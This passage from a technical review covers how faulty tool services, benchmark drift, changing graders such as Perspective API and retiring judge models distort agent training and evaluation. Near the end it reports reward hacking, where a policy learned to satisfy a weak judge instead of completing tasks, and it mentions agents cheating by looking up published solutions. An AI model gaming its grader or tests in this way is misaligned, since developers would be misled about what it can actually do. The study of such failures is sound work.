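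|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 54.9% | 24.0% | 51.0% |
| Trained without recovery and masking | 57.0% | 9.8% | 51.1% |
| Trained with recovery and masking | 59.6% | 30.2% | 56.0% |

Without the protections, reinforcement learning brought almost no overall gain, because a steep fall on the team's own benchmark offset the improvement elsewhere. That benchmark has only 150 tasks, yet it accounts for just over half of the 4.9-point difference between the versions trained with and without the protections. The difference on the public benchmarks is 2.6 points. The experiment doesn't show how much of the difference comes from protection against faulty services, because the same measures also deal with overlong answers and malformed calls.

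Masking can remove the penalty for failures that the agent caused. When the SearchArt team analysed overlong rollouts, it found that many had failed because the agent kept repeating unproductive searches, even though the services were working. The team therefore added a penalty for redundant searching instead of masking every overlong rollout. A simple time limit can't distinguish a slow search service from an agent that searches too much, because both use up the time.

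### Renting sandboxes and running them in-house

A coding agent needs a computer on which its commands take effect, so stored responses are of limited use to it. *Sandman* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes how a team at Amazon first used a managed sandbox service, Amazon's Bedrock AgentCore Code Interpreter, and later built its own. By default, the managed service allowed 1,000 sessions at once and 30 calls per second for starting, using and stopping them.

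The team obtained higher limits for starting and using sessions, but then had trouble stopping them. Rollouts on Python and maths tasks replaced their sessions at the same time, which pushed stop calls to about 117 per second, nearly four times the default limit, and caused rollouts to time out. The training system makes the stop calls, not the policy, so nothing in the model's behaviour would have explained the failures.

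Retries were part of the problem and probably made a short overload much worse. The 117 calls included 8 to 13 attempts to stop the same session. If every session had been retried that often, the calls would have involved only 9 to 15 sessions per second, well within the limit.

The team replaced the service with Sandman, which creates sandboxes on a cluster that Amazon's engineers manage themselves. Sandman created 3.13 million sandboxes in two weeks for 122 training runs, which Yan and colleagues group into four campaigns. For three of these, they estimate how often attempts to start a session succeeded. The last two columns of the table are calculated from their counts of attempts and failures.

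| Campaign | Attempts that succeeded | Requests that succeeded within two attempts | First attempts that failed | Retries that failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 99.73% | 99.98% | 0.2% | 9% |
| B | 96.98% | 99.65% | 2.8% | 13% |
| C | 91.16% | At least 96.69% | 6.1% | 54% |

In campaign C, retries failed nine times as often as first attempts because failures came in bursts rather than independently. Yan and colleagues attribute 99.5 per cent of the failures to unreachable admission webhooks, small programs that check each new sandbox before the cluster creates it. While these programs were down, a retry was more likely to fail than succeed.

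In campaign D, only 69.5 per cent of attempts obtained a sandbox, but hardly any individual run had a success rate near that average. Twelve of the 39 runs had admission problems, and each of their many retries counted as a new attempt, which lowered the average. In the other 27 runs, 99.7 per cent of attempts obtained a sandbox.

Yan and colleagues' training system retries infrastructure failures that it recognises and resamples the rollout if the retries don't help, so these failures need not be scored as zero. It can't do this for failures it doesn't recognise, which can come from a team's own services as well as from an outside provider's. During the campaigns, the program that ran commands inside the sandboxes had a bug that could make it report a failed command as successful. An agent could then have continued working as if a program had installed correctly when it hadn't. The records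 don't show how often this happened.

Running the service in-house made the faults easier to investigate and fix. The team could read the full error traces, limit how quickly each job created sandboxes, and increase the number of copies of the overloaded admission program from one to three. A later test created 38,377 sandboxes without an admission error, but the load was different, so it doesn't prove that these changes solved the problem. Separate jobs can still overload the cluster together, because no limit covers all of them. A customer of an outside service usually can't inspect the provider's system like this and can only retry, wait or ask for a higher limit.

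Yan and colleagues also limit retries inside a sandbox. Repeating a search is usually harmless, but a command that timed out may have done part of its work. If it was adding a line to a file, a second attempt could add the line again. Sandman therefore sends each command only once and leaves the agent to find out what happened.

### Can tools be too stable?

This protection may produce agents that work well only when their tools do. In the earlier example, an agent was right 80 per cent of the time when it searched and 60 per cent when it relied on memory. If searches never fail in training, an agent that would give up after a failed search and one that would fall back on memory both earn an average reward of 0.8, so training favours neither. If 10 per cent of searches then fail in real use, the agent that gives up will be right 72 per cent of the time and the one that falls back on memory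 78 per cent.

Demonstrations used before reinforcement learning can add to the problem. Yin and colleagues discard every demonstration with a failed tool call, so their model sees no examples of recovery at this stage. *SearchArt* discards a demonstration only if more than 20 per cent of its tool calls failed, so its training data can include examples in which an agent meets an error, tries something else and still finds the answer.

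DeepTravel offers some evidence that an agent trained on stored responses can still be useful with live tools. DiDi put the agent into its app, and over three months human raters passed 82.6 per cent of the itineraries they checked. But the paper doesn't give a separate result for requests where a tool failed. The live services may also have been more reliable for ordinary customers than for a training run that sent them thousands of requests.

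Training on unreliable services doesn't reliably make an agent robust. In DeepTravel, the agent trained with real APIs met many failed calls, and its reward showed no clear improvement. Real outages are hard to learn from because they happen at random and affect only some rollouts in a group. A rollout that responds well to a failed search may get a lower reward than one whose search happened to work.

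A more promising approach is to deliberately add faults to a stable sandbox. The developer could replace a small share of the stored responses with timeouts, empty lists or outdated pages. All rollouts in a group should get the same fault when they make the same request, so that the reward depends more on how the agent handles the fault than on luck. The task must also remain solvable, because a group in which every rollout scores zero provides no training signal.

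To test this approach directly, a developer would need to train at least two agents, one with clean stored responses and one with added faults, and then test both with working tools and at several failure rates. Neither the DeepTravel comparison nor Liu and colleagues' experiment included an agent trained with deliberate faults, so we can't tell from them how much robustness it would gain or how much accuracy it would lose when everything works. The added faults would also have to resemble real ones. An agent trained only on clearly labelled timeouts may learn to handle error messages but still trust an empty list of search results.

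## Why can the same answer get a different score months later?

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks for comparing models, often tested by different people at different times. The comparison is fair only if the tasks and the grading stay the same. If a benchmark depends on outside services, those services can change after its release, so a model tested this year may face a harder or easier test than one tested last year, even though nobody has edited a task.

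### ToolBench

ToolBench, released in 2023, gives a model access to thousands of real online APIs and tests whether it can handle requests by calling them. *StableToolBench* (Guo, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) checked how many of those APIs still worked. When GPT-4 Turbo wrote the calls, only 44.4 per cent succeeded.

| Result | APIs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Success | 7,311 | 44.4% |
| Parsing error | 4,247 | 25.8% |
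| Could not connect, timed out or hit a rate limit | 2,426 | 14.7% |
| Not authorised | 1,058 | 6.4% |
| Changed parameters | 591 | 3.6% |
| Not found | 583 | 3.5% |
| Other | 248 | 1.5% |

The largest group of failures, parsing errors, had little to do with outside services. Guo and colleagues traced them to faults in how local API documentation was processed, which they have since fixed. Without those calls, the success rate is about 60 per cent. Some of the remaining failures may have been caused by GPT-4, because the "changed parameters" group includes any error message that contains the word "parameter". There is also no success rate from the time of release to compare with, so the 44.4 per cent doesn't measure how many APIs stopped working later.

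Guo and colleagues also tried to reproduce ToolBench's published pass rates on one group of 200 tasks. They tested GPT-3.5 and ToolLLaMA, an open model trained to use tools. They ran each model both with a single line of reasoning and with search, which let it back up and try another route.

| Model and method | Published | Reproduced | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, single line | 41.5% | 35.2% | −6.3 |
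| GPT-3.5, search | 54.5% | 53.2% | −1.3 |
| ToolLLaMA, single line | 25.0% | 15.0% | −10.0 |
| ToolLLaMA, search | 57.0% | 34.0% | −23.0 |

The two drops for GPT-3.5 could be chance. Guo and colleagues ran it three times with each method, and its pass rate ranged from 31.5 to 37.5 per cent with a single line of reasoning and from 46.5 to 55 per cent with search. ToolLLaMA's drops are harder to explain by chance, and broken tools are a likely cause.

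The grading was unreliable too. ToolBench's judge, another version of GPT-3.5, first decided whether a task was solvable, and any task it labeled unsolvable counted as a pass regardless of the agent's answer. Across those six runs on the same 200 tasks, the number labeled unsolvable ranged from 23 to 68. A published pass rate could therefore change substantially even if the tools and the agent stayed the same.

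To isolate the effect of the tools, Guo and colleagues disabled 0, 10, 20 or 50 per cent of the tools that still worked. Calls to a disabled tool returned a message that the API had not provided any useful information. They graded the results with a more reliable method based on GPT-4 Turbo. Pass rates fell considerably as more tools failed, so failing tools can lower a score even when the model, the tasks and the judge stay the same.

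### A cache and a simulated API

StableToolBench, the replacement Guo and colleagues built, first looks for a stored response to exactly the same tool call. If there isn't one, it tries the live API. If that also fails, GPT-4 Turbo makes up a plausible response based on the API's documentation and up to five real examples.

The researchers then repeated the test with disabled tools, but sent every call to a disabled tool to the simulator. Even with half the tools disabled, none of the eight combinations of model and method changed in score by more than 2 points. The simulated responses were evidently good enough to keep average scores steady. But the agents never had to cope with a missing tool, so the result doesn't show how well they would.

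The cache protects older models from changes in the live API or the simulator better than it protects newer ones. It held about 165,000 responses, many from earlier runs of the older models. When the researchers ran those models again, the cache answered about 97 per cent of their calls. For newer models, which make different calls, it answered 76 to 91 per cent. Calls it couldn't answer went to the live API or the simulator.

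The server also caches simulated responses, so if a live API is down when an agent first makes a particular call, the invented response stays in the cache after the API recovers. For a question about today's weather, Guo and colleagues consider a reasonable temperature sufficient, even if it is wrong. That works for testing whether an agent can use a weather tool, but not for checking its answer against the facts.

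The simulator and the judge were both commercial models, so StableToolBench partly replaced its dependence on thousands of small APIs with dependence on one large one. Guo and colleagues noted that GPT-4 Turbo might change even under the same version number. They tried two versions of the simulator at two temperatures (settings that control how random the output is), and average scores differed by 1.3 to 4.1 points, depending on the agent. They thought the eventual solution would be an open model trained to simulate APIs, which users could keep unchanged, but they judged the open models of the time too weak. For the main results, they used a dated snapshot of GPT-4 Turbo as the judge, though OpenAI could still withdraw that snapshot.

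### Drift and other defects in Terminal-Bench

Careful checking before release doesn't prevent these problems. Terminal-Bench 2.0 consists of 89 tasks that an agent does by typing commands, such as compiling a program or repairing a code repository. Each task has a software environment, tests that grade the result, and a reference solution that should pass them. The benchmark's developers reviewed the tasks by hand and with language models, and tried to cheat the tests, but Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found in *Benchmarks as Software* that 28 of the 89 tasks needed repair.

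In 12 of the 28 tasks, something outside the task had changed, such as a package version or a web page. In 16, the instructions didn't match the tests. In eight, the environment was inadequate, usually because it had too little memory or time. Some tasks had more than one defect. Buchanan and colleagues ran 19 agents on both the original benchmark and the repaired one, version 2.1, and scores rose by up to 12 points.

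Most of the gain of up to 12 points came from repairs for problems other than drift. The averages below are calculated from the study's pass rates for individual tasks.

| Repaired tasks | Number | Pass rate before | Pass rate after | Effect on the score for all 89 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drift only | 8 | 44.8% | 40.2% | −0.4 points |
| Drift, and tests that disagreed with the instructions | 4 | 37.5% | 54.6% | +0.8 points |
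| No drift | 16 | 28.9% | 50.5% | +3.9 points |

Five tasks without drift account for 63 per cent of the total change in pass rates. Buchanan and colleagues attribute the gains on these tasks mainly to fixing tests that had rejected valid solutions. The *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) from Poolside, a company that develops coding models, describes the fault in one of the tasks, which requires a single file that works as both C and Python. The tests required this file to be the only one in the folder, so they failed any agent that had compiled its work there and left the resulting program behind, although the instructions didn't forbid this. After the repair, the task's pass rate rose from 5 to 80 per cent.

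Drift mattered less partly because it often broke only the reference solution. For five of the eight tasks in the first row, the study lists the reference solution as the only part that needed repair. Agents don't see that solution and can often find another way to complete the task when, for example, an old package is no longer available. Most of the small falls in that row are probably due to chance.

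Drift can also raise scores. In a document-formatting task, a broken build left the tests without a correct result to compare answers with, so they accepted some wrong answers. After Buchanan and colleagues repaired the task, its pass rate fell from 53.3 to 36.7 per cent.

The ranking of the agents barely changed between the two versions. The rank correlation was 0.958, where 1 would mean exactly the same order, and no agent moved more than three places. Most of the repaired tasks were hard, so the repairs did little for weak agents, and the two weakest scored lower on version 2.1. The stable ranking helps only when all the agents have taken the same version. The repairs raised scores by about 4 points on average, so an agent tested on version 2.1 could appear to beat an equally good one tested on 2.0.

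Since version 4.0, which fixed 19 tasks and removed eight, Terminal-Bench has used its three-part version number to show what to do with old results. A change in the first part means that agents must run the tasks again, a change in the second means that the old work only needs regrading, and a change in the third means that the old scores still stand. Fixing a dependency at one version ("pinning" it) counts as a change in the third part. That is reasonable if the dependency has not yet changed, but if it changed a month before the pinning, scores from before and after the change may not be comparable.

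Similar defects turn up in other benchmarks. Buchanan and colleagues applied their auditing method to 34 tasks from a draft of Harbor-Index, a collection drawn from 29 benchmarks. It flagged 14 tasks, and human reviewers confirmed defects in 12 of them. Some tasks depended on outside content that could change. In several, the grading code rejected correct reference solutions because it called an auxiliary service under the wrong condition.

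### Package registries and test websites

Running too many benchmark tasks at once can also cause failures. When Poolside ran many Terminal-Bench tasks in parallel, their downloads hit the rate limits of package registries. Some of those downloads were needed for grading, so an agent could finish a task correctly and still fail because the test software hadn't downloaded. Poolside stored its own copies of the outside dependencies for seven tasks and added retries to components that used unreliable services.

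Poolside also repaired stale dependencies in nine Terminal-Bench tasks. Buchanan and colleagues list only four of the nine as drifted. Two others are on their repair list for different reasons, and three aren't on it. The two teams used different infrastructure and may have checked at different times. Drift can depend on both infrastructure and timing, so one lab's audit may miss problems that another lab will run into.

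SWE-bench Verified, 500 tasks based on real bug reports in Python projects, has similar weaknesses. An agent writes a code patch, and the project's own tests grade it. Eight tasks come from Requests, a library for sending web requests, and their tests contact the public website httpbin.org. The site can return errors under heavy load, which can make a correct patch fail. Poolside now sends these requests to its own server first. The tests for another task, from the documentation tool Sphinx, request a page on w3.org. The site now refuses that request, so Poolside changed the task to allow for that.

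These repairs are sensible, but they make Poolside's scores harder to compare with other companies'. Its larger model, Laguna M.1, scored 45.8 per cent on the repaired Terminal-Bench 2.0, compared with a published 41.0 per cent for GLM-4.7, from the Chinese company Z.ai. Poolside also gave each task 32 processors, 48 gigabytes of memory and three hours. Some or all of the 4.8-point lead could come from the repairs and the generous resources. According to Buchanan and colleagues, Z.ai found that repairing the task environments alone raised Claude Opus 4.5's score from 52.4 to 57.9 per cent.

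### Grading the same patch under different conditions

All these comparisons involved rerunning agents, so the answers changed along with the conditions. Yan and colleagues, the Amazon team behind Sandman, kept the answers fixed by repeatedly grading the reference patch for each of the 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks while varying eight conditions, including network access, memory, processor limits and time zone.

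The verdict on 15 of the 500 patches depended on the test conditions. Eleven verdicts changed when the sandbox blocked outbound traffic, and four depended on processor limits. Two more tasks gave inconsistent verdicts even under unchanged conditions. In SWE-Gym, a larger collection of similar tasks, the verdict depended on the test conditions for 115 of 2,401 tasks, or 4.8 per cent. Twenty-two tasks from one library ran out of memory at 8 gigabytes but passed at 16.

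Labs have good reasons to block outbound traffic. Poolside, for example, warns that agents can cheat by searching the web for published solutions. But a lab that starts blocking traffic between two evaluations may see a lower score the second time, even if its agent submits identical patches. On SWE-bench Verified, the 11 affected tasks could lower the score by at most 2.2 points if agents' patches behave like the reference patches. An agent that normally solves 70 per cent of tasks would lose about 1.5 points if it solves the affected tasks at the same rate.

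Yan and colleagues tested only reference patches and empty ones, but the verdict on an agent's patch may depend on other conditions. They saw this with patches that installed substitute packages, where the verdict depended on which user account ran the tests. The tests for two tasks from Django, a web framework, also had a permanent flaw that made them accept an empty patch even when conditions didn't change.

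Speed can matter as much as network access. More than half of the failed attempts on Terminal-Bench 2.1 ended because the agent ran out of time. GPT-5.4 scored about 20 points higher with OpenAI's Codex software than with Terminus-2, a simpler and slower agent program, but the gap closed when Buchanan and colleagues extended the time limit to as much as 32 times the original. A slow model API or an overloaded sandbox service would presumably lower scores too, although the study didn't test this. Terminal-Bench 4.0 now allows eight hours for every task, and the strongest models rarely run out of time.

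### Ordinary variation between runs

Scores also vary when nothing outside the model has changed. For *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus collected 60,000 rollouts on SWE-bench Verified from three models and two agent programs. Single-run scores varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on the run. The standard deviation was more than 1.5 points even at temperature 0, a setting meant to remove most of the randomness from a model's output.

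The table compares this variation with the changes described above.

| What changed | Change in score |
|---|---|
| Months between two ToolBench tests of ToolLLaMA with search | −23 points |
| Terminal-Bench repairs, most affected agent | +12 points |
| Terminal-Bench repairs, average | About +4 points |
| Z.ai's repairs to Terminal-Bench environments, Claude Opus 4.5 | +5.5 points |
| Blocked outbound traffic on SWE-bench Verified | At most −2.2 points, estimated from reference patches |
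| Nothing except the choice of run, SWE-bench Verified | 2.2 to 6.0 points between runs |

The largest changes far exceed the ordinary variation on SWE-bench Verified, but that comparison makes them look slightly more unusual than they are. Terminal-Bench has only 89 tasks, so chance affects its scores more. The 12-point rise was also the largest among 19 agents, and the largest of many changes is usually due partly to chance. The average rise of about 4 points is more reliable.

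Small changes are easy to miss. If s is the standard deviation of a single run, and each of two evaluations averages n runs, then the standard deviation of the difference between them is

s × √(2/n)

If the standard deviation between runs is s = 1.5 points, the difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of 2.1 points. Two evaluations of an unchanged agent will therefore often differ by 2 points and occasionally by more than 4, which makes the 1.5-point loss from blocked traffic hard to detect. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting it at the 5 per cent significance level, a team would need about 16 runs before the change and 16 after.

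Poolside runs each benchmark four times and reports the average, which halves the standard deviation but doesn't correct for drift. If a package has disappeared from a registry, all four runs will fail in the same way, and their close agreement may make the result look more trustworthy than it is. Regrading saved answers is a much more sensitive check because it removes the agent's randomness. This allowed Yan and colleagues to identify 11 individual patches affected by the network, an effect that would be hard to see in an agent's overall score.

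### Aborted tasks

On live websites, some tasks end before the agent has had a fair chance, for instance because a site blocks the browser or the connection drops. Suppose an agent attempts 100 tasks, passes 60, fails 30 and has to abort 10. Its success rate is 60 per cent if the aborted tasks count as failures and 66.7 per cent if they are excluded (60 out of 90). In this example, the choice of counting rule changes the score by 6.7 percentage points, which is as large as many reported improvements.

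The success rate over all tasks depends on both the agent's ability and the condition of the web. If websites become stricter and 20 of 100 tasks are aborted the next month, the same agent might pass 53 of the other 80. Its success rate over all tasks would fall from 60 to 53 per cent, while its rate over completed tasks would stay at about 66 per cent.

The second rate is steadier, but using it means assuming that the aborted tasks were about as hard as the others and that the agent didn't cause them to abort. Suppose another agent clicks so quickly that websites take it for a bot and block it in 30 of the 100 tasks. If it passes 49 of the remaining 70, its rate over completed tasks is 70 per cent, higher than the first agent's 66.7. But it passes only 49 per cent of all tasks, compared with the first agent's 60, so a user who needs all 100 tasks done would be better off with the first agent.

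We don't know how the aborted tasks would have turned out, so we can only say that the first agent would have passed between 60 and 70 of its 100 tasks. With more aborted tasks, the range becomes too wide to be useful. Buchanan and colleagues left infrastructure failures, such as sandbox crashes and interruptions at model providers, out of their analysis of why Terminal-Bench attempts fail. These failures made up roughly 27 per cent of the original attempts. If an agent passed 60 per cent of the remaining attempts, its pass rate over all the original attempts could be anywhere from 44 to 71 per cent.

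*OpenWebRL* uses both kinds of success rate for its web agents. The official rate comes from tests with a paid cloud browser service that solves CAPTCHAs (puzzles meant to block bots) and keeps sessions stable, so fewer tasks should fail for reasons unrelated to the agent. On three benchmarks that use live websites, the four-billion-parameter agent's official rate was 74.1 per cent for WebVoyager, 67.0 per cent for Online-Mind2Web and 64.0 per cent for DeepShop. The second rate leaves out tasks that ended because of blocked pages, lost connections and similar problems. The researchers present it as an estimate of how well the agent performs without the paid service.

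The difference between the two rates doesn't measure the effect of aborted tasks, because the tests also used different settings. The official tests used a temperature of 0.6 and the paid browser service, while the tests for the second rate used a temperature of 0 without the service. To measure the effect of the denominator, the researchers would need to calculate both rates from the same rollouts.

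Even the official rates are hard to compare across time. OpenWebRL takes many of its competitors' scores from earlier reports, and the websites may have changed since then. The paper warns that this could particularly affect WebVoyager, the oldest of its three benchmarks. OpenWebRL uses a version of WebVoyager with 595 of the original 643 tasks, in which other researchers had removed impossible tasks and updated outdated ones. A score on the original 643 tasks would have a different denominator, even if no website had blocked the agent.

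## What happens when the grader is another company's model?

When a grader belongs to another company, that company can change it or shut it down while other people's benchmarks and training runs still depend on it. Perspective API is a well-documented case of both. This free service from Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary, scores the toxicity of a text from 0 to 1. Jigsaw defines a toxic comment as one that is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and likely to make people leave a discussion. *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) found 241 papers that use or study the service, including 61 that use it to evaluate language models and 29 that use it to remove toxic text from training data.

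Jigsaw retrained the model behind the service from time to time. It announced only some of the updates, and callers couldn't ask for an older version.

### Old texts with new scores

*On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* (Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues, 2023) measured the effect by sending old texts to the service again. It started with RealToxicityPrompts, a dataset of about 100,000 sentences, each split into a prompt and a continuation. Researchers give the prompts to a language model and use Perspective to score what it writes next. The dataset's creators had scored the sentences before September 2020, and Pozzobon and colleagues rescored them in February 2023.

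| | Published scores | Scores in February 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts rated toxic (above 0.5) | 21,744 | 11,676 |
| Average score of the prompts | 0.29 | 0.19 |
| Average score of the original continuations | 0.38 | 0.28 |
| Whole sentences scoring 0.75 or more | About 25,000 | 5,228 |

The number of toxic prompts fell by 46 per cent according to the paper's counts, though its text gives 49. About 10,000 prompts went from toxic to non-toxic, and only 232 went the other way.

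Many of the new scores look like improvements. The score for a prompt about Semen Padang Football Club, an Indonesian team, fell from 0.87 to 0.01, and the score for "Are you developing an IoT product" fell from 0.78 to 0.02. Scores rose for several prompts with obvious obscenities. But even if the grader improved, researchers can't fairly compare two models if they score one before the change and the other after it.

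This happened in HELM, a Stanford benchmark that adds new models over time and keeps the old models' scores. In April 2023, less than six months after HELM's launch, Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the stored outputs of all 37 models. HELM's main toxicity measure, the share of outputs rated toxic, changed for 13 of them, which shifted 24 places in the ranking. OpenAI's text-curie-001 went from 10.7 to 9.0 per cent and climbed from 35th place to 23rd. Another OpenAI model, text-davinci-002, stayed at 10.1 per cent but dropped three places.

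The ranking was more stable at the top, where the least toxic models were still the least toxic. Most of these came from Cohere, where Pozzobon and colleagues worked. Someone using the old scores would have reached much the same conclusion about which model was safest, but could have picked the wrong one when choosing between two models in the lower half.

Scores copied from an earlier paper can also make a new method look better than it is. UDDIA, a method from late 2022 for making models less toxic, was compared with rival methods using scores for the rivals from a 2021 paper. The comparison used expected maximum toxicity, which takes the highest score among 25 continuations of each prompt. When Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the same texts a few months later, UDDIA's figure fell from 33.2 to 23.6 per cent, and they found no announcement from Jigsaw that would explain the change. With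 every method scored by the same version, UDDIA looked more toxic relative to its rivals than it had in the original comparison, as we would expect if the rivals' original scores came from a version that rated text as more toxic.

Researchers need to rescore the prompts as well as the models' outputs. They usually report separate results for toxic and non-toxic prompts, and if they keep the 2020 labels, the "toxic" group still contains thousands of harmless prompts like the one about the football club. Models tend to continue harmless prompts harmlessly, so including these prompts makes the models look safer than they are. When Pozzobon and colleagues updated the prompt labels too, measured toxicity went up again, especially for toxic prompts.

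### The end of Perspective API

Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives 31 December 2026 as the last day of service and offers no direct help with moving to another tool. Jigsaw stopped taking requests for access or higher quotas after February 2026, so a team without access can't do a last round of scoring.

After the shutdown, nobody will be able to score a new model on the same scale as the old ones. Benchmarks such as RealToxicityPrompts will need a different grader to continue, and ranking old and new models together will require regrading the old models' outputs. This is possible for HELM because it published those outputs, but not for papers that reported only an average score.

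Hartmann and colleagues have released Perspective's scores for 5.9 million text snippets from 77 datasets, so that developers of a replacement can run it on the same texts and see where its scores differ. The release contains record identifiers and scores but not the texts, which users must get from the original datasets. Some social media posts may no longer be available. Developers also can't use the release to find out how Perspective would have scored text written by future models.

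None of the obvious replacements solves the whole problem. OpenAI's free moderation service uses the alias omni-moderation-latest, so switching to it would create the same kind of dependence. Detoxify, the most widely used open alternative, runs on the user's computer and changes only when the user updates it. But it was trained on datasets Jigsaw released, so it reflects Jigsaw's idea of toxicity. According to its documentation, it scores profanity as toxic "regardless of the tone or the intent of the author".

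Hartmann and colleagues also object that the field used Perspective to label data, to filter training text and to grade the resulting models. Perspective too often rates African-American English as toxic. A developer who filters with it will remove harmless text in that dialect, and the trained model will be worse at understanding and writing it. A toxicity test that uses Perspective again won't detect the loss, because the model gets a good score for avoiding the dialect. The argument is convincing, but Hartmann and colleagues support it only with documented biases and a review of how papers used the tool, and did not measure how much worse the trained models became.

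### What a snapshot fixes

Users of judge models can often specify a snapshot, which Perspective's users could not do. OpenAI's page for GPT-4.1 lists the alias gpt-4.1 and only one snapshot, gpt-4.1-2025-04-14. A team that used the alias has therefore probably had the same judge as a team that used the dated name, though the alias did not guarantee this.

A snapshot fixes the model, but a score also depends on what the developer sends it and how a program parses the reply. In *OpenWebRL*, the judge receives the task, the agent's final answer, three recent screenshots and a list of the agent's actions, and must answer SUCCESS or NOT SUCCESS. A program then searches the reply for "NOT SUCCESS" before it searches for "SUCCESS", because the first phrase contains the second. In the opposite order, it would pass every rollout that the judge had failed.

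If the program finds neither of the phrases it looks for in the judge's reply, it records a 0. If a team switched to a judge that writes "the task is complete" instead of "SUCCESS", the program would therefore give good rollouts a 0 without raising an error. A judge timeout is less harmful because the training code can mask the rollout.

The provider also controls which settings a caller can use. Developers often run judges at temperature 0 for more consistent verdicts. According to Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, the API version of 21 October 2026 removes temperature and two related settings, and returns an error for any request that includes one of them. Earlier API versions still accept them for older models. A team that upgrades can therefore keep its judge's snapshot but not its old settings. Because it produces an error, this change would be much easier to detect than an unannounced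 change to the model behind a snapshot.

### When the provider retires the judge

Anthropic gives at least 60 days' notice before it retires a publicly released model, and requests to the model fail after that. It retired Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 30 November 2026, 61 days after giving notice and 14 months after the model's snapshot date of 29 September 2025. Anthropic recommends Claude Haiku 4.5 as the replacement for its older small models, but promised only not to retire it before 15 October 2026. Haiku 4.5 was still active at the start of December, though Anthropic could give notice at any time.

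Some training runs last longer than sixty days. The main *DR Tulu* run took 70 days, so a run of that length could start with a judge that had no retirement date and lose access to the judge before the end. Using a model name without a date in it wouldn't prevent this. When Anthropic retires Claude Opus 4.5 on 22 January 2027, the undated name will stop working too.

OpenAI also retires dated snapshots. *Deprecation notice*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum with the text of a company email, lists several that OpenAI planned to shut down on 23 July 2026. One is computer-use-preview-2025-03-11, a model that operates a web browser. *OpenWebRL* reports success rates on Online-Mind2Web of 67.0 per cent for its four-billion-parameter agent and 58.3 per cent for computer-use-preview. The second figure comes from earlier reports, so changes to the websites may explain some of the gap. After the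 shutdown, outside researchers can't check this by running both agents on the same day.

The benchmarks in that comparison need OpenAI's models for grading too. WebVoyager and DeepShop use GPT-4o as the judge, and Online-Mind2Web uses o4-mini. When OpenAI retires those models, the three benchmarks will be in the same position as RealToxicityPrompts.

Some kinds of reproduction remain possible after a judge model is retired. Pozzobon and colleagues distinguish between reproducing a study's values, its findings and its conclusions. If a team published its judge's verdicts, others can recalculate the pass rate, but they can't rerun the retired judge to reproduce the verdicts themselves. If the team also published the rollouts, others can test with a different judge whether one agent still beats another. The conclusion may hold even if every pass rate changes. In HELM, for example, many ranks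 changed, but the least toxic models stayed at the top. However, Perspective is a classifier without fixed versions, so the size of its changes tells us little about how much results would move if one judge model replaced another.

Anthropic acknowledges that when it retires models, researchers lose access to them for "ongoing and comparative studies". The company has committed to preserving the weights of its retired models and hopes to make past models publicly available again at some point. *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* reports that Claude Opus 3, retired on 5 January 2026, was the first model to go through the company's full retirement process. Because the weights are preserved, old work could still be regraded, but researchers can't do this until Anthropic restores access.

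### Training a replacement judge

A team can avoid these problems by running its own judge. *OpenWebRL* originally used GPT-4.1, and the 43,200 judge calls in a typical training run cost about $545.50. It then collected 12,500 rollouts with GPT-4.1's verdicts and trained a smaller, eight-billion-parameter model to predict both the verdict and the reasoning behind it, a technique called distillation. The smaller judge costs much less to use, and no provider can change or retire it.

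The table shows the success rates of two four-billion-parameter agents that differed in which judge graded them during training.

| Judge during training | WebVoyager | Online-Mind2Web | DeepShop | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 74.1% | 67.0% | 64.0% | 68.4% |
| Distilled judge | 68.9% | 67.3% | 68.7% | 68.3% |

The averages are almost equal partly because the agent trained with the distilled judge scores 5.2 points lower on WebVoyager but 4.7 points higher on DeepShop. WebVoyager has 595 tasks and DeepShop only 150, so the loss amounts to about 31 tasks and the gain to 7. If every task counts equally, the agent trained with GPT-4.1 as judge leads by 70.6 to 68.4 per cent. With one result per judge, we can't tell whether the judge caused this gap or whether two runs with the same judge would have differed as much. Either way, the distilled judge was good enough to train a strong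 agent.

When the researchers used Qwen3-VL-8B as the judge without distillation, the training reward was higher than with GPT-4.1, but the agent did substantially worse in evaluation. They call this reward hacking, meaning the policy learned to satisfy the judge instead of completing the task. A team that chose its judge by training reward alone would have chosen the worst of the three judges. In experiments by Egashira and colleagues, judge errors that a policy can trigger on purpose were also the most destructive kind.

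The distilled judge agreed with GPT-4.1 on 89.8 per cent of 500 rollouts it had not seen in training. This figure measures how well it imitates GPT-4.1, not how often it is right. If GPT-4.1 were wrong on 10 per cent of those rollouts, the distilled judge's accuracy could range from 79.8 per cent, if the two disagreed only where GPT-4.1 was right, to 99.8 per cent, if they disagreed wherever GPT-4.1 was wrong. The upper figure is very unlikely, because the distilled judge learned from GPT-4.1's verdicts, including the wrong ones.

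Distillation is most likely to preserve systematic errors, which do more harm in training than random ones. If GPT-4.1 regularly passes shopping answers that name a suitable product but ignore the price limit, the training data will teach the smaller judge to do the same. If GPT-4.1 misreads a single screenshot, there is no pattern to learn, and the smaller judge may get similar cases right.

A test that uses the original judge can't reveal these inherited errors. *OpenWebRL* used GPT-4.1 to grade its agents' evaluations during training, and the curves for GPT-4.1 and the distilled judge were very similar. Some of that similarity could come from errors the two judges share. The final results in the table are better evidence because GPT-4o and o4-mini graded them, although those models also come from OpenAI and may have some of the same weaknesses.

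A distilled judge may also do worse on rollouts from other agents. The researchers tested theirs on AgentRewardBench, a set of 1,302 rollouts from five web-agent benchmarks. Only 72.8 per cent of the rollouts that the judge passed were labelled as successes in the test set. GPT-4o did worse on this measure, at 68.1 per cent, but it recognised more of the successful rollouts (80.3 per cent, compared with 72.5). The researchers consider their result a lower bound, because these rollouts lacked the step-by-step browser feedback that their judge normally sees. A developer who changes the agent's tools or output format may therefore need to recheck the judge, or even retrain it.

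### Running a large judge in-house

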